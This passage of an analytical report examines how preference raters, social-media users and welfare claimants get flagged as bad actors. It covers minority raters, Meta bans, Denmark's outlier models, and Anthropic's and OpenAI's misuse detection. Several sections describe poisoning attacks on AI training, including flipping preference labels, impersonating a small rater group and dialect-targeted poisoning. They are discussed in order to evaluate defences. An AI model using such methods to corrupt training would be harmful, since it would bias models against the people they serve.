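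Results with real raters were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained models to predict how different groups would rate texts for politeness and offensiveness. Training on NUTMEG's labels worked better than using a majority vote, MACE or the raw ratings for politeness, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. In the simulations, the spammers clicked at random, a kind of spam that all the older filters could already find.

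NUTMEG also needs to know which group each rater belongs to, so a company would have to collect personal details such as race or religion. Ivey and colleagues suggest that the company could infer the groups from behaviour instead, though they did not test this. *Beyond Majority Voting* groups raters by how they agree with each other. But forty accounts that all tell the same lie also agree with each other, and if the software grouped them together, NUTMEG would treat the lie as that group's sincere opinion. The model also cannot compare a rater with anyone if she is the only member of her group.

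### How much disagreement groups explain

NUTMEG treats any departure from the group's answer as spam, so it works well only if honest disagreement is mostly between groups. Recent research suggests that much of it occurs among members of the same group.

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed more than 205,000 ratings from four datasets of harmful language. Its model gave each rater their own baseline, so a few habitually strict people could not make a whole group look strict. In two of the datasets, no trait such as age, gender or ethnicity had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. In the hate-speech data, older conservatives tended to give lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals tended to give higher ratings than younger ones. In the other of these two datasets, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's.

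Maurer and colleagues divided the 4,309 raters in a third dataset into two halves with similar mixes of traits, and only about half of the effects appeared in both. A developer who used one half to learn how a group rates would be partly wrong about members of that group in the other half.

Other studies also find that traits explain only part of the disagreement. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) had people label harmful posts about US elections. The strongest link it found was between political ideology and labelling a post as speculation, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education together explained only a limited part of the differences between raters. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, warns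 against assuming that a person labels the way their group does.

In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) asked whether any grouping of raters could explain why their ratings were polarised, meaning that the ratings formed more than one peak. For each comment, they looked for a set of at least three raters whose ratings formed a single peak. In two datasets with about five raters per comment, some comments had no such set. They suggest that the few people who rated these comments did not include the group that would explain the split. Small numbers of raters could also produce this result. If five people give ratings of 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5, the ratings of any three of them will have a gap that counts as polarisation. In the two DICES datasets, which have at least 69 raters per conversation, they always found a set that was not polarised.

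Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that race was significantly linked to polarisation in three of their four datasets, and gender in two. They estimate that about 20 raters per comment are enough to measure such links reliably, but many datasets have only three to five.

A filter based on groups would therefore protect the believer only when she agrees with her community, and would penalise her otherwise. It would not protect a viewpoint minority that doesn't correspond to any recorded group, such as people who want every answer in rhyming couplets.

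### Falsified preferences

A rater who wants to change a model's behaviour is harder to find than a careless one. Falsifying training data or feedback for this purpose is called poisoning. Wu and colleagues describe how an attacker might sign up as a rater, pay existing raters or take over their accounts, and then reverse some comparisons to promote or demote certain answers. They tested this on reward models that use the Bradley–Terry formula. The attacks' success varied widely, but in some cases reversing less than 1% of the comparisons was enough for the attack to succeed. Defences designed for other kinds of poisoning had limited effect.

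An agreement filter is unlikely to catch such a person, because he can answer honestly nearly all the time. If the typical rater in the table falsified five of his 100 answers, he would still agree with the majority on at least 85, compared with the believer's 70.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, don't try to identify the falsified comparisons. They work with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without building a separate reward model. For a simplified class of models, they can calculate in advance how much reversing any one comparison would affect training. The effect is larger the more the two answers differ, and it does not depend on which answer the rater chose. Their method has three steps:

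1. The developer estimates the largest number of comparisons that an attacker could have reversed, *K*.
2. The software ranks all the comparisons by how much reversing them would matter.
3. It removes the top *K*, or gives them less weight, and trains on the rest.

The resulting error comes from losing honest data and from any false comparisons that remain. The researchers tested the method on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of them reversed, a deliberately severe attack. They measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on honest data, with 0 meaning no difference. When the attacker had reversed the most influential comparisons, removing them cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. The benefit was much smaller against an attacker who was steering the model towards a particular behaviour. Removal combined with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model gave a distance of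 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

When attackers had falsified only a small share of comparisons, the defence could do more harm than the attack. The developer also has to guess *K*, much as shopping sites had to tell older detectors how many fake accounts to find. The mathematical guarantee fails if the guess is too low, and the software throws away more honest data if it is too high.

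This approach has an advantage for dissenting raters because it ignores who gave an answer and whether anyone else agreed. But it might still harm a minority more than other people. If the believer's community disagrees with the majority mainly when two drafts are very different, the software will tend to remove the comparisons that would have trained the model on the community's preferences.

### Why keeping every rating doesn't protect minorities

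If a company keeps every rater to avoid removing dissenters, spammers can dilute the minority's answers. Suppose 20% of honest raters find an answer harmful, but 15% of all raters are spammers who press "safe" every time. The recorded share who find it harmful falls to 17%. If the company then takes a majority vote, the minority's view disappears. *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models trained on majority labels predict a decisive preference for one answer even when raters are divided.

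Some methods don't take a vote. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains a set of reward functions so that the share of them scoring an answer higher matches the share of raters who preferred it. This requires neither the raters' identities nor predefined groups. But it would reproduce the spammers' 15% along with everyone else's answers unless someone removed the spammers first.

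*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that the mix of raters and the way developers handle disagreement can change how a model behaves. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, where a narrow choice of respondents can amplify bias. It recommends publishing each rater's answers instead of only the averages. If developers also published the answers of the raters they removed, outsiders could check whether those raters were spammers or dissenters.

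Poisoned feedback may also be aimed at a minority. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) found that a small amount of poisoned training data made two small language models more toxic towards prompts in African American English, with little change for standard American English. The poisoned data were example answers, not preference ratings, but someone could try the same with ratings.

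In such a case, an agreement filter could help the attacker. Suppose 100 honest raters judge a draft that contains a veiled insult to the believer's community. The five raters who belong to the community call it harmful, and the other 95 miss the insult and call it safe. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites an earlier argument that the majority may be systematically wrong when the people a statement targets are a minority of the raters. An attacker who calls the draft safe agrees with the majority, so the filter keeps the attacker and removes the five raters who understood the insult.

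Giving the community its own answer, as NUTMEG does, would solve this if all raters were honest about whether they belonged to it. But if six attackers claimed to be members, they would outnumber the five real ones and could decide what the software records as the community's opinion. Outnumbering the other 95 raters would take 96 attackers, so this attack is easiest against the smallest groups. The company could ask for proof of membership, but few people would want to prove their religion to a company in order to label drafts.

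## Whom do moderation and fraud systems wrongly flag?

A rater who fails a company's screening loses some paid work and any influence on the model. When a social network or a welfare agency flags someone by mistake, that person may lose customers, friends or part of their income.

Most of these systems don't measure rarity. A social network usually acts on complaints from other users or on a classifier trained on examples of posts that do and don't break a rule, and either one can still treat unusual people badly. A classifier trained on few posts about gender surgery may label them as pornography. The number of complaints depends on how many readers a post offends. Suppose a site reviews any post that receives 20 complaints, and two posts that break no rule each have 10,000 readers. The post that offends one reader in 1,000 gets 10 complaints and stays up without review, while the post that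 offends one in 100 gets 100 and is reviewed.

### Who loses posts and accounts

*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) reports on two surveys of social media users in the United States. The first asked 909 adults whether, in the past year, a site had taken down their content or account for reasons they disagreed with. The researchers recruited extra members of racial minorities, LGBTQ people and conservatives to compare the groups.

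| Group | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Very liberal | 30% | 7% |
| Black | No significant difference from white | 16% |
| White | No significant difference from Black | 10% |

The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, income, education and other traits. Trans participants' odds of losing content were 3.2 times those of other participants, and their odds of losing an account were 4 times as high. Conservatives' odds were 1.8 times those of moderates for losing content and 2.9 times for losing an account. Black participants' odds of losing an account were 2.5 times those of white participants. The account figures are based on small numbers. Fewer than 30 trans participants and fewer than 30 conservatives had lost an account.

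The survey counted removals that people disputed, which were not necessarily mistakes. For example, it would count the removal of a hateful post if the person answering sincerely thought the post was fine. The researchers could not check any of the answers against the platforms' records.

Their second survey gives a better idea of who was wrongly flagged. Two of the researchers read 207 conservative, trans or Black participants' descriptions of what sites had removed, and compared these with the sites' published rules where they could. They judged that 14 of the 66 trans participants and 2 of the 70 conservatives had content removed as "adult" even though it followed the rules. By contrast, 14 of the conservatives had lost content that was clearly false, compared with 2 of the trans participants. Among the 100 Black participants, 11 had lost posts about racism or racial justice, as had one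 conservative.

Tumblr removed one trans participant's photograph of themselves with their chest taped in a way they said the site allowed. Another had content showing cats napping and playing with feathers removed as "inappropriate sexual content". Facebook allows nudity in pictures of gender surgery, but people and software may both mistake such a picture for pornography if they don't know it comes from a support group. Some of the conservatives' complaints were much weaker. One man objected when Facebook took down his statement that he hated LGBT people, which he called "just truth".

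The researchers had only the participants' descriptions of their posts, and a person who feels wronged may leave out the worst part. All four researchers also describe themselves as politically liberal, and people with other politics might have disagreed with some of their judgements about what was offensive. Political sympathy is less likely to have affected their judgement of the cases involving cats.

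The surveys provide little evidence of how the sites found these posts, because participants couldn't see whether a classifier, a complaint or an employee had started the process. Of the 200 people who had lost content, 68% thought the platform itself had removed it, about 23% blamed a moderator or administrator who was also a user, and about 14% were unsure. Three people described organised campaigns of complaints against them. None of the participants' answers suggested outlier detection.

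Evidence about automated systems is scarcer because the companies hold the records. Haimson and colleagues recount press reports about a system that Facebook was considering for Instagram in 2019. The company's researchers found that the system would automatically disable Black users' accounts 50% more often than white users'. According to those reports, managers stopped the research, and the company later adopted similar rules without testing them for racial bias. The 50% figure covers all disabled accounts, so it doesn't show how many of the decisions were wrong.

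Haimson and colleagues also cite evidence that moderation tools associate expressions from African American English, such as "imma" for "I'm going to", with hate speech and threats. Other tools may score slurs as toxic even when LGBTQ people are using them about themselves. A classifier can learn such errors from its training examples if the people who labelled them misread a dialect. An outlier detector would probably be less likely to flag a dialect as more people used it, but a classifier trained on bad labels would make more mistakes.

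User complaints can also be biased. Haimson and colleagues cite research in which reporting tools favoured majority norms, and cases where Tinder removed trans people's accounts after other users reported them as "fake". These users may have been reacting to how unusual the profiles looked. This is probably the closest ordinary moderation comes to outlier detection, although the software isn't programmed to do it.

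### When groups behave differently

A neutral rule, enforced accurately, will still produce unequal punishments if one group breaks it more often. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared hashtags about the 2020 US presidential election and sampled 9,000 of them, half of whom had used a hashtag supporting Donald Trump and half one supporting Joe Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

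The Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. To measure quality, the researchers had eight professional fact-checkers rate 60 news sites. Because conservatives might reasonably distrust fact-checkers, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and the result was about the same. They found similar associations between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets, which covered 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

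The suspensions and the links differ by similar ratios, but this doesn't prove that Twitter suspended anyone because of the links. The researchers say that their analysis doesn't rule out bias and that the users they studied don't represent Americans in general. They argue that unequal suspensions alone cannot show whether a company is biased. Co-author David Rand said this argument would apply equally if liberals had shared more misinformation and lost more accounts.

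A company might still be biased in deciding what counts as misinformation. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied a system in which the company does not make that decision. On X, volunteers write Community Notes about misleading posts, and a note counts only if a diverse set of users agrees with it. By this standard, 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats were misleading. The researchers found no meaningful excess of Republicans on X that could explain the gap. Volunteers choose which posts to examine, so the ratio may partly reflect whose posts attract their attention. But a system that requires agreement across a diverse group should be less prone to partisan complaints than one that only counts complaints.

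The group that fares worse may depend on the rule a platform enforces. Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025), in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, analysed how more than 13 million Twitter users shared posts by members of Congress between 2009 and 2019. The posts liberals shared scored higher for toxicity on a standard classifier than those conservatives shared. A platform that removed toxic posts might therefore take down more from liberals, even if removing false claims would affect conservatives more. Toxicity scores are also doubtful if the classifier can't tell a slur from a joke between friends.

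Tech Policy Press' *What does research tell us about technology platform censorship* reviewed the wider research and found little empirical evidence that platforms moderate conservatives disproportionately because of their politics. This is compatible with the high removal rates among conservatives in Haimson and colleagues' surveys, since many of their removed posts did seem to break the rules. Differences in how often people break rules explain the trans participants' removals less well, because many of them described losing posts that appeared to be allowed.

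### Data that would separate bias from conduct

Suppose a site's detector flags 1,680 of the 10,000 users in group A and 495 of the 10,000 in group B (invented figures). Members of group A are 3.4 times as likely to be flagged. Two very different situations could produce these numbers.

| Group and situation | Users who broke the rule | Rule-breakers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Total flagged |
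|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if its members break the rule more often | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80 of 8,000 (1%) | 1,680 |
| A, if the detector is biased against it | 500 | 400 | 1,280 of 9,500 (13.5%) | 1,680 |
| B, in both situations | 500 | 400 | 95 of 9,500 (1%) | 495 |

In the first situation, an innocent member of either group has a 1% chance of being flagged. In the second, an innocent member of group A has more than a 13% chance. No one could tell these situations apart just by counting the people the site had flagged, or by surveying only those people.

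To tell them apart, the site would need to draw a random sample from each group, including users it had not flagged, and have human reviewers check what those users did. The reviewers should see enough context to understand each post, but not the detector's decision or, where possible, the author's group. The site could then compare the groups' false positive rates.

Successful appeals are a poor measure of whether a detector is biased. In the first situation, the detector flags innocent people in both groups at the same rate, yet 19% of the flags in group B are wrong, compared with 5% in group A. If everyone with a good case appealed and won, a larger share of group B's flags would be overturned. The detector might then look biased against B, when the difference would arise because a smaller share of the people flagged in B had broken the rules.

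The samples also have to be large. A site might check 1,000 innocent people from each of two groups and find 10 false flags in one group and 20 in the other. Even if the detector treated the groups identically, chance would produce a gap at least that big about one time in ten. Checking also doesn't help much if the reviewers make the same mistakes as the detector. Reviewers who misread African American English, for example, would confirm the detector's false flags and report that it was working well.

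Outsiders can test a classifier by giving it pairs of posts that mean the same thing in different dialects. Because the meaning stays the same, the test doesn't depend on who breaks the rules more often. But it doesn't show how often such posts occur or what a human moderator would do next. Measuring either requires the companies' data, which have become harder to get. Tech Policy Press notes that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to study posts on its platforms, and that X has restricted access to its data and raised its fees.

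### The 2026 account bans at Meta

Thousands of people have complained that Meta wrongly banned them. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts several cases that the *New York Times* reported in July 2026. Camille Hanson and her husband, who live in Portugal, taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta told her she had broken its rules on fraud and deception and that it would delete the accounts. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and said she could not ask for another review.

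Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken them over. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but she made no progress until the newspaper intervened. If the hackers posted the material, the system may have correctly detected the conduct but attributed it to the wrong person. A conduct signal can fail in this way regardless of how unusual the account's owner is.

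The cause of the other bans is mostly unclear. In March 2026 Meta said it would give AI more power to judge accounts and handle appeals, and later laid off thousands of people, including some who had done that work. Many users blame the change, but a Meta spokesman said older tools had issued all five bans the newspaper asked about. He also said the new AI tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations.

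Meta gave no starting figure, so a 13% reduction doesn't show how often the tools are wrong or whether the number of wrongful bans has risen or fallen. If the spokesman meant 13% fewer mistakes per decision, and Meta made 20% more decisions because software is cheaper than staff, total mistakes would rise by about 4%. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals, but a signature doesn't confirm that a ban was wrong, and some people who complain about any moderation system will have broken its rules.

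Meta's figures and the complaints don't break down the bans by group, so they can't show whether minorities fared worse. Nothing in the reported cases suggests that Meta looked for rare preferences. The accusations were about specific conduct, such as fraud.

The appeals seem to have been the more serious failure. Similar software that checks the same account again will probably produce the same result without new information, such as proof that someone else had control of the account. Constantin describes one influencer whose account Meta restored, banned again days later over copyright, and restored a second time.

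### Unusual households in Denmark

Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that pays most Danish welfare benefits, has come much closer to treating rarity as a sign of wrongdoing. It looks for people whose households or living patterns are unusual, and investigates some of them for fraud or error. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) examined this system using interviews and partly blacked-out documents. The authority reportedly had about 60 models in 2019, and Amnesty International obtained documents on four:

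| Model | What the authority wants to find | How the model works |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Employment | Maternity claims based on sham jobs | A classifier that learned from about 30 known cases |
| Unusual Sickness Absence | Suspicious patterns of sick leave | A clustering method that groups similar records and picks out odd ones |
| Really Single | People claiming as single who may have a partner | An outlier detector |
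| Model Abroad | People who may have left Denmark without saying so | Classifiers that estimate how strong a person's ties are to other countries |

Thirty cases are very few to train a classifier on, which makes the authority's interest in outliers easier to understand. Denmark pays extra child allowance and pension supplements to single people, and officials can't check a register to find out whether someone has a secret partner.

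Really Single uses a method called an isolation forest. The software picks one input at random, such as the size of a person's home, and splits the records into two groups at a random value. It keeps splitting until each record is alone, then repeats the process many times. Records that end up alone after only a few splits are outliers. Suppose seven single claimants have homes of 55 to 75 square metres, and an eighth has one of 190. A random split between 55 and 190 has an 85% chance of falling above 75, which isolates the eighth claimant immediately. A claimant with 65 square metres, in the middle of the group, takes at least two splits to isolate.

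The usual formula turns the number of cuts into a score between 0 and 1:

*s* = 2^(−*h*/*c*)

Here *h* is the average number of cuts a record needs, and *c* is the number expected for a typical record. With samples of 256 records, *c* is about 10. A record that needs 10 cuts scores about 0.5, and one that needs 4 scores about 0.76. That input makes it equally easy to isolate a widow who has stayed in the family home and a man who hides his girlfriend in a house of the same size.

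The known inputs to Really Single include income, marital status, whether the person has lived with a partner, how long they have lived in the area and in Denmark, and a housing score based on floor area and number of rooms. For a father with a new child, the model also uses how long ago he was single. Based on estimates in the documents, the scores for housing and for unusual residents appear to affect the result a lot. Amnesty International infers that the model probably flags people living alone in large homes and people in small homes with many residents. One official gave the example of 20 adults registered in a two-room flat.

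These inputs are at least relevant, because where and with whom a person lives is obviously connected to whether they are single. A taste for old-fashioned forms of address has no obvious connection to fraud. An outlier detector should therefore do better if its designers choose relevant inputs than if it searches a whole preference profile for anything odd.

In 2023, 54% of the cases that investigators opened from Really Single were legitimate. The other 46% is a high precision for outlier detection, though it includes honest errors as well as fraud. How much the model contributed depends on the base rate, which is unknown. If 5% of all claims to be single were wrong, reaching 46% would take a likelihood ratio of about 16, but if 20% were wrong, a ratio of about 3.4 would be enough. Staff may also have raised the precision by discarding weak cases before opening an investigation. Amnesty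 International says that the authority must make sure false positives do not occur, a standard no system of investigation could meet.

The official definition of living together makes the 46% harder to interpret. The guidelines for caseworkers say there are "no fixed boundaries" between being single and cohabiting, and that two people can count as cohabiting without being in a relationship. So some people the authority recorded as correctly flagged may have reasonably believed they were single.

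### Who is likely to look unusual

Amnesty International argues that the models put migrants, ethnic minorities, disabled people, older people and people on low incomes at greater risk of investigation. It could not measure this because the authority refused to release the data needed to test for bias. Instead, it argues from differences in how people live. It cites a 2022 study in which 3% of older people from the Danish majority lived in extended families with children and grandchildren, compared with 14% of older Arab people, 22% of those from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. If a model treated such households as unusual, it would affect older people from Pakistan about 14 times as often as those from the majority. Recent immigrants also have short periods of residence, and poorer people may share crowded homes because they can't afford anything else.

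This shows how a disparity could arise, but not how large it is. An extended family may be common enough among pensioners not to count as unusual, or another input may offset its effect. The weights needed to determine this were redacted in most of the documents.

The interviews describe people whose lives don't fit the official idea of a household. One disabled people's group introduced a man who had been married for 46 years. His wife had moved into a nursing home because of her disability. Their municipality wrote that they should register as separated, and he had to sign a letter saying they were still married. A former official recalled a divorced couple who lived on different floors of the same building, shared an old car and ate together twice a week with their three children. His staff argued about whether the couple were one household.

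Both cases show how hard it can be to clear one's name after a flag. An adviser to older people said that pensioners become anxious when they have to prove they are not a couple, and that electricity or water bills were among the little evidence they could offer. The interviews don't show how common this anxiety is, or whether it leads people to give up benefits they are entitled to. Neither case shows that an algorithm made a mistake, since investigators also act on tips from neighbours and other authorities. The divorced couple's case predates Udbetaling Danmark, and the husband did not say that a model had selected him.

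Model Abroad raises a different problem because it uses citizenship directly. It rates the strength of a person's ties to foreign countries compared with those of other people on benefits. The authority then focuses on people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area and selects those whose living conditions seem most unusual. An immigrant with an unusual household could therefore be at a disadvantage twice, first for the foreign ties and then for the household.

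An official defended the use of citizenship by saying that foreign pensioners have more reason to move back to their families. That may well be true on average, but a difference in averages is weak evidence about any one person. Amnesty International argues that tax residence would be a simpler and less intrusive check.

### The authority's reply and what followed

In a reply published two weeks after the report, Udbetaling Danmark (2024) said that much of the criticism was factually wrong, and that it had no legal power to use data on ethnicity or religion and did not do so. It confirmed that it used citizenship, which it does not regard as sensitive. In an earlier response to Amnesty International, it said that citizenship had a low weight, that ties to Denmark counted for more than ties abroad, and that its check picked out only people with weak or no ties to Denmark. It also rejected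 the claim that its models amount to "social scoring", which European law prohibits.

Its main defence was that software never stops or reduces anyone's benefits. Caseworkers investigate each case, and the person can respond and appeal. This makes a false flag much less harmful than an automatic ban like those at Meta, though the person still has to answer an official's questions about their private life.

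The reply also gives figures for the check on pensioners who may have moved abroad. The software first excludes 98% of pensioners, then ranks the rest by how puzzling their cases look. In 2023 the authority opened 351 cases and made 36 decisions against pensioners, worth 9.2 million kroner, or about 256,000 kroner each. If those decisions all came from that year's cases, about one investigation in ten found something wrong, a much lower share than for Really Single. The pensioners in the other 315 cases might not consider this proportionate, but the authority does, because it pays out 260 billion kroner a year and each discovery prevents further losses.

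No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the Danish models since then. In June 2026 Amnesty International went further and called for a ban on government risk profiling in general (*Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*, Computer Weekly, 2026). Amnesty also wants public bodies to stop using such systems before a ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

Denmark's Data Ethics Council was more cautious in a September 2026 guide to how algorithms can systematically treat groups differently without knowing anyone's ethnicity, sex or age (Dataetisk Råd, 2026). It warned that removing one kind of bias can make another worse, and urged authorities to understand which kinds they are accepting when they adopt a system. Later that month, Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026) reported on a draft law that would make it easier for Danish public bodies to use AI on citizens'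 data and in casework. Critics said the draft did not set clear enough requirements for keeping people in control, a safeguard that Udbetaling Danmark had relied on for much of its defence.

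## How do AI companies identify malicious users?

AI companies can see what users want because users type it into the chatbot. Udbetaling Danmark, by contrast, has to guess from floor area whether a pensioner has a secret partner. In their main published descriptions of their monitoring, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, say they search for particular kinds of forbidden conduct. They could also use conversations to build preference profiles and look for rare ones, but those descriptions don't mention doing this.

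### Signals on an account

Much of this search relies on classifiers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude, each prompted or trained to detect one kind of violation during a conversation. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to write spam or malware, Anthropic can steer Claude's answer by adding instructions or, in a few cases, stop the answer.

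OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also lists classifiers, along with reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching. A hash is a short code computed from a file, so software can recognise a copy of a known illegal image by comparing codes. Like signature-based detection in computer security, hash matching finds only what someone has already catalogued, but it can still find many images. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), hash matching produced 12,614 of the company's 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026. A classifier for uncatalogued images produced 2,018.

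Both companies also look at an account's history. For some risks, such as hacking, Anthropic summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together. This can reveal conduct that looks harmful only in aggregate, like the forty letters from forty banks. At OpenAI, trained staff read a flagged conversation in context and consider any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. If OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

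Other signals concern the user's location, age and identity. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic may ban people for signing up from a country it doesn't serve or for being under 18, and that it now asks some users for government-issued ID. Neither company's overview mentions payment details, which would be an obvious thing to check for fraudulent sign-ups.

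Of the two companies, Anthropic comes closest to outlier detection, because it compares signs of abuse, such as a sudden spike in an account's activity, with typical usage. The believer's preference for old-fashioned forms of address would not cause a spike, but a student rushing to finish a thesis might cause one.

OpenAI may also temporarily apply extra checks to every request, whatever the subject, from people who send many cybersecurity or biology requests that its software flags as risky, according to an OpenAI help page. This rule depends on how dangerous a topic is, not how rare it is, so it would still apply to virologists even if they were half of all users. But it probably affects a few small professions much more than everyone else.

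AI companies may do more to detect misuse than they publish, since a full description would help people evade detection. Public information therefore doesn't rule out that some company scores users by how rare their preferences are.

### How Clio groups conversations

A classifier looks for a harm that somebody has thought of in advance. To find others, Anthropic built a system that summarises and groups conversations, so that staff can see how people use Claude without reading what they wrote. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it ordinarily works:

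1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A standard method called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each conversation to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until little changes.
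4. Clio discards any cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
5. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
6. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private. This includes anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people.
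7. Clio arranges the clusters into broader and narrower categories, which staff can explore on a map.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the original categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to sort, because the researchers generated the artificial ones from a neat list of categories. They found no private information in the final clusters from 5,000 real conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a company could afford to run Clio often.

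In safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. If a cluster looks suspicious, designated reviewers may read its conversations. Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Anthropic took no automatic action against accounts based on clusters alone, because a cluster might include people who had broken no rule.

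### Abuse that many accounts share

Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together, and the company removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually close an account for one violation of that kind, but it closed these because they were coordinated.

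The keyword accounts were a group anomaly. Each closely resembled many others, so an outlier detector that looked at one account at a time would probably have missed them. But clustering would just as readily group thousands of honest users who had pasted the same prompt from a popular website, so a fair decision depends on what reviewers find when they investigate the accounts.

Whether a company can see a very small group depends on which rules apply. Suppose the assistant's company analyses a random tenth of its 10,000 users and discards clusters with fewer than ten accounts (both invented figures). The sample will include about five of the fifty believers, so any cluster made up only of them will be discarded. This protects their privacy, but the company loses a chance to learn that its assistant serves them badly. In a safety investigation, the same cluster of five would stay visible,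 and staff could identify its members.

K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so a very unusual request may not get its own and can end up in the nearest large one, under a title that doesn't describe it. The believer's and the fraudster's letters might both end up in a general cluster about formal correspondence. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio may group rare topics poorly and that it isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

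### Which conversations the classifiers got wrong

Anthropic also used Clio to check its classifiers. A Claude model rated how concerning conversations were from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so one measure accounted for about half the variation in the other.

Some clusters contained harmless conversations that the classifiers often flagged. The classifiers flagged people who wanted help with a CV, possibly because the personal details in a CV made the request look like an attempt to track somebody. They also flagged programmers with questions about security or networks, and Dungeons & Dragons players who were discussing how much damage their characters could do with a flaming sword.

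The classifiers flagged job seekers because their requests happened to share features with forbidden ones. Rarity doesn't explain the flags, since job seekers are common users.

The classifiers also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules prohibited. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and only 31% in a cluster about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Claude might still have refused requests in the conversations that the classifiers missed.

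The ratings came from an AI model, which may have made some of the same mistakes as the classifiers. Averaging over clusters can also hide errors, because a classifier could wrongly flag half the letters from the believer's community and barely change the flag rate of a large cluster.

### What gave influence campaigns away

In serious cases, investigators combine evidence from inside and outside the chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a case from August that began with AI-generated posts on social media. The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, asked for comments, mostly in English, and told it to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. They connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia.

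OpenAI matched the comments to posts on five platforms, many of which promoted a supposed institute of experts in Israel. Thirty-four of the 36 articles it sampled from the institute's website were copies of other people's work. The site attributed one article on migration policy to an Australian professor of food science.

Some of these signals would be weak evidence by themselves. Plenty of people use VPNs for privacy, and a Russian émigré applying for jobs might ask ChatGPT to make her English sound less Russian. She would be much less likely to post the results under the name of a fake institute.

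*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes two campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October. The Russian operators used an invented person to run a research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Both groups wrote mostly in their own languages and used VPNs.

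The Russians also used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their bosses. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut "helped get them caught" (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). Some of the reports took credit for events the operators had nothing to do with, so OpenAI had to check what had happened.

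OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts, probably from China, and presents covert interference as the problem. Rare opinions did not give the accounts away. Someone who wants to influence a public argument has good reason to express views that many people already hold, so a detector that flagged unusual opinions might have missed such accounts and flagged a sincere person with eccentric views.

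Threat reports describe only the campaigns that a company caught and chose to disclose. They don't show how many it missed or how many innocent accounts its investigators looked at.

### Researchers whom the safeguards blocked

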